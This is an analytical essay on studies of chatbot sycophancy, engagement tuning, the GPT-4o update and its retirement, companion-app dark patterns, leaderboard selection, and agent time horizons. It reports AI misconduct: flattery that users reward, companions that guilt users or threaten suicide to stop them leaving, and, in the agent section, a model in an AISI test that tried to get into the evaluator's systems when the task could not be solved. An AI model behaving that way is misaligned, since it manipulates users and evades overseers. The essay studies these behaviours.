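Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute where Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to take the opposite view.

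On seven-point scales, participants who talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, a fall of about 10%. In the imagined disputes, this willingness fell by 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

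Participants rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted the source of those replies more. In the live conversations, they rated their likelihood of using an approving chatbot again 0.61 points (13%) higher. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

The experiment shows only that people prefer roughly the present level of sycophancy to a far lower one. The approving chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did, so the experiment did not test higher levels. The other chatbot was instructed to disapprove regardless of what the user had done, and few companies would sell such a product. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, partly because readers often took neutral replies as approval.

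In a similar experiment by Hall and Hart (2026), reported by the Korean blogger Lee in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026), 438 people each discussed a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. One validated the user's thinking, one challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour. People found the validating chatbot more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, and they wrote longer and more developed messages. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one, which suggests that existing products are already close to the agreeable end of the range tested.

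Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political opinions with about 3,000 people. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, chatbots instructed to validate users made them more extreme and more certain. People enjoyed disagreeable chatbots less and were less inclined to use them again, but their views did not become less extreme. Hedrih (2026) adds in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written impressions for words such as "objective" and "fair", and found that about 7% of people described the approving chatbot with such words, similar to the 8% for the disapproving one. Users who mistake agreement for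 neutrality are unlikely to avoid sycophantic chatbots, even if they want unbiased advice.

### A neutral alternative and three weeks of use

In one study from *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 Americans described a personal problem and had a short conversation about it with each of three chatbots: a sycophantic one, a neutral one and one that challenged them. The chatbots were labelled only A, B and C. Ordinary models tend to agree with users, so the researchers made the neutral chatbot by having a model write each reply and then removing any validating language in a second pass. When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with the one-third expected by chance. The rest split fairly evenly between the other two.

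People who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Another of the studies, in which 391 people rated the support they had received, had a similar result. The sycophantic chatbot scored higher than the neutral one on emotional support and on making people feel valued, but about the same on practical information.

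Testing whether people tire of flattery takes more than one conversation. In the longest of the studies, 1,364 people either used no chatbot or had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. Those with the sycophantic chatbot consistently felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. Their sense of being understood also grew faster over the three weeks than it did among those with the neutral chatbot, although neither chatbot had any memory of earlier conversations.

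The appeal of agreement did not fade over the study's three weeks. The study is weaker evidence about whether users would stay for months, because the researchers paid participants and 84% of those with a chatbot completed every session, with no significant difference between groups. Each person also used only one of the chatbots, so the study could not show whether people tire of hearing the same praise from every chatbot they use.

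The downsides were small and easy to overlook. People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. If users don't connect a downside this small with their assistant, it won't affect which assistant they choose.

### Making an ordinary chatbot more agreeable

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether people want more sycophancy than they already get. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 Americans, each of whom completed 10 of 30 decision tasks. Most tasks came from economics, such as splitting money between savings and shares, forecasting a company's earnings or deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either on their own or after talking to a chatbot for about three minutes.

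The chatbot came in two versions. The ordinary one had a prompt designed to imitate products such as ChatGPT. The more sycophantic one was also instructed to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning and in their reasons. To check that the versions differed, Conlon and Schwardmann had another model count the arguments each chatbot raised for and against the participant's leaning. Supporting arguments made up 62% of the total from the ordinary chatbot and 77% from the more sycophantic one. The underlying model was GPT-4o in half of the conversations and GPT-5.2 in the other half.

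After each conversation, participants rated it and said whether they wanted the same chatbot or a different one for a later task. They knew that one of these choices would take effect for 1% of participants. The table shows how the extra instruction and the newer model changed their answers.

| | Usefulness (1–5) | Enjoyment (1–5) | Wanted the same chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.52 | 3.51 | 65% |
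| Effect of the more sycophantic instruction | −0.07 | −0.03 | −1.5 points |
| Effect of GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o | +0.18 | +0.12 | +5.3 points |

The drop of 1.5 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −3.1 to +0.1, so it may be due to chance, but the data almost rule out a preference in the other direction. Participants preferred the newer model by a clearer margin, for reasons unrelated to additional sycophancy.

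A simple calculation shows how little an effect of this size would move a market. Suppose that two assistants share all the users, and that anyone who wants a different assistant switches to the other one. If users leave the more sycophantic assistant at a rate l_S and the ordinary one at a rate l_O, the flows balance when the more sycophantic assistant has a share of

l_O / (l_S + l_O).

With the experiment's average, the leaving rates would be about 35.75% for the more sycophantic assistant and 34.25% for the other, so the more sycophantic one would have 48.9% of users. The same calculation gives GPT-5.2 about 54% of users against GPT-4o. On tasks like these, a company would gain more by improving its model than by changing how much the model agrees with people.

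### Advice that brought people closer together

The experiment also tested the common worry that an agreeable chatbot pushes people's decisions further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions on the same task. Without a chatbot, the two groups ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. After a conversation with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth, even though the chatbot had mostly supported what the person already thought. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap almost unchanged.

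This is probably because the chatbots also supplied information. In tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary chatbot. With the extra instruction, the chatbot mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, which may also explain why participants found it less useful.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and correct for it. In a simplified version of their model, let e be the strength of the evidence for the user's leaning, b the amount by which the chatbot exaggerates it, and b̂ the exaggeration that the user expects. The user then acts as if the evidence were

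e + b − b̂.

If the evidence is −10, meaning it counts against the user's leaning, an exaggeration of 15 does no harm as long as the user expects it. If the chatbot exaggerates by 30 and the user still expects 15, the evidence seems to be +5 and the user becomes more confident in a mistake. The data fit this account in one respect, since the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who often use AI, who should have a better idea of what to expect.

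Expecting flattery is the closest thing to protection against it in these experiments, because it weakens flattery's influence on people's decisions. Flattery may still appeal to them, though, since people can enjoy praise they don't entirely believe.

### No rise across 102 models

To see how sycophancy was changing across the market, Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. A few of the earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but the average has shown no upward trend since 2024. The estimated trend is a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year (p = 0.77), which implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 1.8 points a year to a rise of 1.3.

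This result supports half of the early forecast. Every model with preference training showed sycophancy, but sycophancy didn't keep increasing as developers made models larger and trained them more. For the period since 2024, a forecast of no change would have been more accurate than a forecast of a steady rise.

The measure covers only a model's first reply to 60 messages about economic decisions, so it may miss emotional validation or a model that gives in after several objections. The researchers scored replies with no arguments in either direction as 50%, which pulls models' scores towards the middle. They also had to use a different model to rate releases after April 2026. Two other measures, of agreement and flattery, also showed no significant trend.

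We also can't tell from a flat trend in sycophancy across models whether users or companies are keeping it flat. Users may be content with the present level, or they may want more while companies hold it down, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update. In the second case, sycophancy could rise again once companies relax their efforts.

### What the experts got wrong

Before publishing their results, Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict them. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the chatbot to be sycophantic, but 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the choices of opposite groups further apart, when in fact it brought them closer together.

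Most of the experts who predicted the right direction did so for the wrong reason. About 14% of the experts expected choices to converge, and nearly three quarters of these thought flattery would backfire by annoying people or making them suspicious. Only about 4% of all the experts predicted convergence for some other reason. If flattery did backfire, the more sycophantic chatbot should have brought the groups closer still, but it had the opposite effect. A correct forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understands the mechanism.

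The experts were wrong about the consequences of a trait, as were the flu experts who expected subclade K to be unusually harmful. Nobody asked them whether users would prefer the more sycophantic chatbot, whether companies would supply it or how sycophancy would change over time, so the survey does not show that experts are bad at forecasting markets. All 249 answers concerned the results of a single experiment, so they amount to one test of a widely shared belief. Conlon and Schwardmann think the experts may have overestimated the effect of sycophancy because the survey drew attention to it just before they made their predictions.

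The survey justifies some caution about arguments that flattery from models will mislead users and that misled users will come back for more. Most specialists accepted that flattery would lead to more extreme choices, but on average it did not in this set of tasks.

### A preferred level of agreement

People preferred a sycophantic chatbot in some experiments and slightly disliked additional sycophancy in another. These results are compatible if users prefer a certain level of agreement and assistants are already near it. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may have adjusted their models to the level users like.

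A simple formula shows how this could work. Let s be a chatbot's level of sycophancy, s* the level that users like best, and suppose that appeal falls with the square of the distance between them:

appeal = −k(s − s*)²,

where k sets how much users care. The advantage of a more sycophantic chatbot at level s₂ over a less sycophantic one at level s₁ is then

k(s₂ − s₁)(2s* − s₁ − s₂).

This is positive whenever the midpoint between the two chatbots is below s*. For example, if the preferred level is 65 on an invented scale from 0 to 100, people would strongly prefer a chatbot at 80 to one at 10, because the midpoint is 45. But they would slightly prefer a chatbot at 62 to one at 77, because the midpoint is 69.5. The second difference in appeal is about a twentieth the size of the first, so we would expect a large effect in one experiment and a tiny opposite effect in the other.

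Selection towards an intermediate value, which biologists call stabilising selection, leads to a different forecast from the one Perez and Sharma's results suggested. Models that start below the preferred level should become more sycophantic, and those that start above it less so, until this trait gives users little reason to choose one model over another. The rise in sycophancy that Kirk and colleagues observed when they trained a model on people's preferences would fit this pattern if the model began below the level those people liked.

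The formula is only a guess about the shape of people's preferences. No experiment described here has offered the same people several levels of sycophancy, from open disapproval to far more agreement than current products give. Rehani and colleagues' ratings suggest that users may also prefer different levels of different parts of sycophancy. If so, an assistant could stop complimenting users but keep agreeing with them.

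### Other reasons the results could differ

People may want different things from advice about a quarrel and advice about an investment. In Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, sycophancy made people feel understood but didn't change how good the information seemed. Feeling understood clearly helps someone upset about a friend, but it does little for someone estimating a tax bill. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more interested in talking to the chatbot about tasks that were complex or had a correct answer, and less interested in talking to it about moral ones. If the difference in purpose explains the results, people prefer more sycophancy for personal problems, and an assistant that adjusts to the topic should do better than one with a fixed style. Average sycophancy on economic tasks could then stay flat while relationship advice became more sycophantic.

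How the researchers measured preference probably matters less. Cheng and colleagues, and Hall and Hart, relied on what people said they would do, while Conlon and Schwardmann gave a few participants the chatbot they asked for. But Conlon and Schwardmann also collected ordinary ratings of usefulness and enjoyment, and these too were lower for the more sycophantic chatbot. Their incentive was also weak, because each person's choice had only a 1% chance of affecting one conversation of a few minutes.

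Longer use could strengthen or weaken the preference for sycophantic assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the feeling of being understood grew over three weeks, which would favour the sycophantic assistant. But Hall and Hart's participants learned more from the chatbot they liked less. If what they learned helped them later, and they remembered where it came from, they might come to prefer that chatbot. Three weeks is probably too short to test this.

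Finally, an average can hide large differences between people. In the three-way choice, 45% of participants picked the neutral or the challenging chatbot. If preferences vary this much, companies that tailor assistants to each user could make them far more agreeable for some people and less agreeable for others without changing the average. Conlon and Schwardmann's test of 102 models would not detect this, because every model received the same opening messages and no information about the user.

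## What happened when deployed assistants were tuned to please

Several companies have tuned chatbots on the reactions of real users. These cases include a step that preference experiments leave out, in which the company decides how much weight to give those reactions and what to do when its own staff disagree with them. They are the most direct evidence of commercial selection for pleasing behaviour, but most of the information about them comes from the companies themselves.

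### How a flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is the best-documented case. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In this update, it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to these signals and tried to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI reported that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but it believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

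A simple model shows how changes that look harmless separately can have this effect. Suppose that a share w of the total reward comes from users' ratings and the rest from the main signal. A flattering answer gains a points on the ratings and loses b points on the main signal. Flattery then raises the total reward if

wa > (1 − w)b, or equivalently w > b/(a + b).

OpenAI's accounts do not include the real weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. If flattery gains 2 points on users' ratings and loses 1 point on the other measures, it raises the total score once users' ratings carry more than one third of the weight. One change that shifts 20% of the weight to users' ratings would stay below that threshold, but two such changes together would exceed it.

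*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the release decision in more detail, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, thought HH tried too hard to prolong conversations and gave too much praise, but OpenAI went with the users' data and released HH.

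The accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company's main failure was giving the warning too little weight, and better tests might not have changed the decision.

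Soon after HH became public, users complained of absurd flattery, and one got the chatbot to agree that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage, then rolled HH back. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The complaints don't show that the average user disliked HH. Neither account gives usage figures for the days it was live, and the people who complained online were a tiny part of the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week. Most users may have liked HH as much as the testers did. If so, the company withdrew HH because of a vocal minority and its own embarrassment, neither of which an A/B test measures.

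The correction was also only partial. OpenAI went back to a version from late March called GG, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates, including GG, had been too sycophantic. The company did not want to lose GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. GG's sycophancy survived partly because it came with more valuable traits, just as a mutation can spread because the virus carrying it has other advantages.

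### New launch rules and rare harms

After the rollback, OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes to let volunteers try a model before launch. These changes would let staff block a model that users liked, but outsiders can't easily check how often they do.

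A veto may be necessary because A/B tests are bad at detecting rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If an update doubled this rate, we would expect a test with 10,000 users in each group to show about 7 cases in one group and 14 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. Someone would also have to count the cases, and in spring 2025 OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

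Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Without a comparison group, these reports can't show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused. The HH version was also live for only a few days, so most of the crises probably involved other versions.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made the less validating GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. Older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5 (Willison, 2025). Users objected, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back, and by 12 August all paying users could choose it again. ITPro's *OpenAI thought it hit a home run with GPT-5* reports that he also promised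 to make GPT-5 warmer.

The campaign continued under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 of its posts. About 27% expressed emotional attachment to the model, such as companionship, and 13% described relying on it for practical purposes, such as work. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. These posts show why supporters wanted to keep the model, but not how many supporters there were, since one person can post hundreds of times and users who were happy with GPT-5 had no reason to use the hashtag.

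In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, reporting that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). Users revolted a second time, partly over the newer model's colder personality (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI did not give way. GPT-4o had been available in ChatGPT for 641 days, 451 of them as the default. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models remain available to developers through its programming interface (API). According to Wu, however, on 17 February OpenAI removed the later version used in ChatGPT from the API, leaving a fixed version from November 2024 as the most recent.

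The 0.1% figure probably understates how many people liked GPT-4o. If it refers to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025, it amounts to about 800,000 people. But only paying users could choose the model after August, and if one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who could choose it. Those users also had to select it from a menu. From September, OpenAI could move sensitive or emotional conversations to another model regardless of the user's selection, which may have led some people who preferred GPT-4o to give up on it.

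Users could prefer GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery. OpenAI's announcement mentions its warmth, its conversational style and its use for generating creative ideas. The company had used this feedback in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and users could now set how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT should be. ChatGPT therefore still offered warmth after OpenAI removed the model that had made it popular, and even GPT-5.1 was gone from ChatGPT within a month of GPT-4o. A forecaster in August 2025 would have been right to predict that ChatGPT would become warmer, but a prediction that GPT-4o would remain available would have proved wrong after six months.

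It is harder to say whether sycophancy came back with the warmth. Conlon and Schwardmann found no upward trend in sycophancy across the market, but they tested only first replies about economic decisions. Commercial pressure to please users continued. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange", according to four employees. A memo linked to his message set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

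The GPT-4o episode is only one case, so we can't infer from it how often a company in OpenAI's position would release a sycophantic model or withdraw it. The outcome depended heavily on a few people's decisions. If OpenAI's managers had sided with the Model Behavior team in April, outsiders would probably never have heard of HH.

### Rewarding longer conversations

The GPT-4o accounts describe the trait that users rewarded but give no figures for how strongly they rewarded it. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, measured the effects of engagement training on real users. Its paper, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), did not examine which behaviours produced those effects.

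A team trained a small model on records of past conversations to predict how users would react to a reply. The chatbot then drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the best predicted reaction. In A/B tests, this increased average conversation length by up to 70%. In a 30-day test, the team compared chatbots using three versions of the predictor with a chatbot that had none.

| What the predictor looked for | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users retained after 30 days |
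|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 percentage points. The predictor that produced the longest conversations was the worst of the three at keeping users, so a company that wanted people to come back would have picked the wrong version if it had chosen by conversation length. "Engagement" is therefore too vague for a forecast, since it covers measures that can favour different behaviour.

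These effects are large, although the chatbot used GPT-J, a weak model by today's standards with more room for improvement. The gain in retention was still growing at the end of the 30 days. But only some of one app's users received the improved chatbot, so the test could not show whether its advantage would last once every app used the same method, or fade as a successful flu variant's advantage does when the variant spreads.

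Meta has since used a similar process to train 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, each partly on conversations with earlier ones (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *CharacterFlywheel*). Meta released eight of them to the public and tested each for seven days. Seven of the eight increased engagement, with gains of up to 8.8% in what the company calls breadth and 19.4% in depth. If new versions were equally likely to raise or lower engagement, at least seven of eight would raise it only 3.5% of the time.

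This is the closest thing to a repeated experiment in a real market, though all eight versions belong to one lineage and Meta had already filtered out weaker candidates. It is again uncertain which trait caused the gains. The models also became much better at following instructions about their characters, with violations falling from 26.6% to 5.8%, and people may have talked to them more for that reason.

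Meta also relied less on users' behaviour than its goal might suggest. Because signals from users were noisy, its main reward came from trained annotators who judged which replies were more engaging. Meta used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help choose training examples. It also filtered out comparisons between replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model would not learn to earn reward through those features alone.

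### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps, which offer simulated friends and romantic partners, have more to gain from users' attachment than general assistants do. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, cite a count of 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025. They examined five of the most popular and found that all of them used dark patterns, designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. In HiWaifu, for example, closing a chat brings up an invitation to talk to similar characters.

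Rauh and colleagues picked the apps with the most users, and all of them have these designs. This does not show that the designs made the apps popular, because unsuccessful apps might use them just as often.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) provide better evidence of cause in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, chat with six companion apps and say goodbye, 1,200 times in all. In 37% of cases the companion replied with an emotional tactic to delay the departure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting that it had something else to say. They then tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 American adults. The most effective tactic increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but from a low base, since people who have said goodbye usually stop writing.

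People stayed because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying themselves. The tactics also made people more inclined to leave the app for good and criticise it to others, especially when the companion sounded needy or coercive. Whether a company finds such a tactic worthwhile therefore depends on how long it measures the effect.

Suppose that a user has a chance c of abandoning the app after each session, so the expected number of sessions is 1/c. A tactic makes every session longer by a fraction g and raises the chance of leaving to c′. It increases the user's total time on the app only if

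c′/c < 1 + g.

If sessions become 10% longer but the chance of leaving rises from 5% to 6%, total use falls by about 8%. A company that tests only session length would adopt the tactic anyway. One that tracks users for months should drop it, provided people leave as often as they say they would; De Freitas and colleagues measured only the intention to leave.

For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 long-term users, all young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories. Users described companions that coaxed them to keep talking, said they needed care and sometimes begged for love. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Some users stayed for a long time despite this behavior. The sample is too small and too selected to show how common the behavior is.

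People may rely more on chatbots for companionship over time. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 chatbot users a second time and found that those who had interacted more intensively at the start reported more companionship and self-disclosure later. It also linked sustained companionship to less contact with other people and, through that, to lower well-being. These links do not prove that chatbots caused either change, because people who were already becoming isolated may have turned to chatbots more. If chatbots did cause the isolation, a company that measured only use would record success while its users became more isolated.

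### Publishing the best of 27 variants

Companies also tune models for strangers' votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, visitors enter a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores. On its scale, a model that leads another by d points should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 38 points means winning about 55% of the time.

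In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Chatbot Arena let some companies test many variants privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. This favours variants that voters like, but also variants that were lucky in the voting. Singh and colleagues showed the role of luck by submitting two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

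A company that submitted 27 identical copies could expect its best score to be about 20 points too high through luck alone. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 11, and the best of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. Many of the paper's contributors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclosed this, and the test with identical copies does not depend on their opinion of the site.

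Meta's announcement of Llama 4 in April 2025, quoted by Willison, credited an "experimental chat version" of its Maverick model with a score of 1417. That version ranked second on LMArena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. But Meta released a different model to the public, without the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version to suit human preferences. The Decoder (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer and more heavily formatted answers, and that the standard version ranked 32nd.

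A drop of 30 places is much more than luck would explain. Style probably explains much of it, but Meta may have changed other things too, so the case can't show how many places the emojis were worth. Forecasters who used the leaderboard to predict what people would soon be using would have been wrong about Llama 4, because Meta tuned one variant for the voters and gave its customers another. LMArena then tightened its rules and added the public version to the ranking.

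Leaderboards also reward companies that learn from voters. When Singh and colleagues increased Arena data from zero to 70% of a model's training mix, the model's win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, so the companies whose models appeared most often also had the best chance to learn what voters like.

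### What lawsuits and state laws penalise

When an engaging chatbot gives dangerous encouragement, users and their families bear most of the harm, while the company keeps the revenue. Lawsuits can make the company pay for some of that harm. A 16-year-old discussed suicide with ChatGPT before killing himself, and his parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. By the end of November, the company faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* also counts seven complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions or paranoia.

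After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A week later it announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model, and it later added alerts for parents. The lawsuit may have sped up these measures, but the company had already been studying vulnerable users for months. The lawsuit can't explain why GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 nearly three weeks earlier.

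Companion apps have faced similar claims. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle lawsuits by several families, including one over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. A settlement sets no precedent, so other companies still don't know what a court would hold them liable for.

State laws are more specific. Since 5 November 2025, New York has required companies that offer AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, has similar requirements and adds reminders for children to take breaks. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000. A company that earned an extra $2 per user by breaking such a rule would lose money on the violation if more than one user in 500 won $1,000.

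Neither law forbids a chatbot from flattering an adult or pleading with one who says goodbye, but other legal tools might apply. Chen and Hiniker point to the Federal Trade Commission's order against the dating company Match Group, which had used notifications such as "someone likes you" to draw people back. The order restricts deceptive advertising and requires the company to make cancelling easier. In December 2025 dozens of state attorneys general warned OpenAI, Meta, Google and other companies that sycophantic and delusional chatbot answers might already break state laws, and asked for safety tests before release and independent audits. A warning letter carries no direct penalty, but it makes it harder for a company to claim later that it did not know about the risk.

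So far, companies have faced legal costs mainly over how their chatbots treat children and people in crisis, where the harm is most visible. They can respond by treating some users differently instead of making their chatbots less agreeable for everyone. OpenAI had introduced age prediction in most markets by January 2026 and was also working on a version of ChatGPT that would give adults more freedom.

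## Persistence in AI agents: evidence from evaluations and usage records

A company that hires a coding agent can judge it by something firmer than how a conversation felt. If the program still doesn't run when the agent stops, a person has to finish the job. Suppose that finishing by hand costs H, and that a more persistent agent raises the share of finished jobs from a₁ to a₂ but uses extra computing worth Δc on each job. The buyer gains from the extra persistence if

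(a₂ − a₁)H > Δc.

If a job costs $50 to finish by hand and a more persistent agent completes 80% of jobs instead of 60%, the buyer saves $10 a job on average and should accept any extra computing cost below that. Programmers are expensive, so buyers of coding agents have good reason to reward persistence.

### Finishing, continuing and breaking rules

An agent may finish a long job because it has the ability, because it doesn't give up, or because it breaks a rule in its way. Any of these can be present without the others. An agent that keeps going for hours may still produce nothing useful if it lacks the ability, and a very capable one may stop halfway to ask whether it should go on. Breaking a rule can take less persistence than following it if the forbidden route is shorter.

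*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cybersecurity test that accidentally separated persistence from ability. A model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated environment, but staff had misconfigured the task, so no amount of ability could have solved it by permitted means. The right response was to stop and report failure. Instead, the model wrote code, ran it on an outside service on the open internet and tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. On a task with a solution, the same persistence might have looked admirable.

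### Task length at even odds

The best-known measure of what agents can finish comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the length of each task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

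P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task for a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026. Those two endpoints alone give a doubling time of a little over four months, but the comparison is rough because the later figure comes from a new, harder set of tasks.

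Buyers usually want an agent that succeeds more than half the time. If β were 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about seven hours. Success can also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A buyer with one type of job might therefore find the agent completely reliable or useless, depending on the job.

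The growth rate of AI time horizons is better established than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the task times as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

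Progress also depends on the type of work. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

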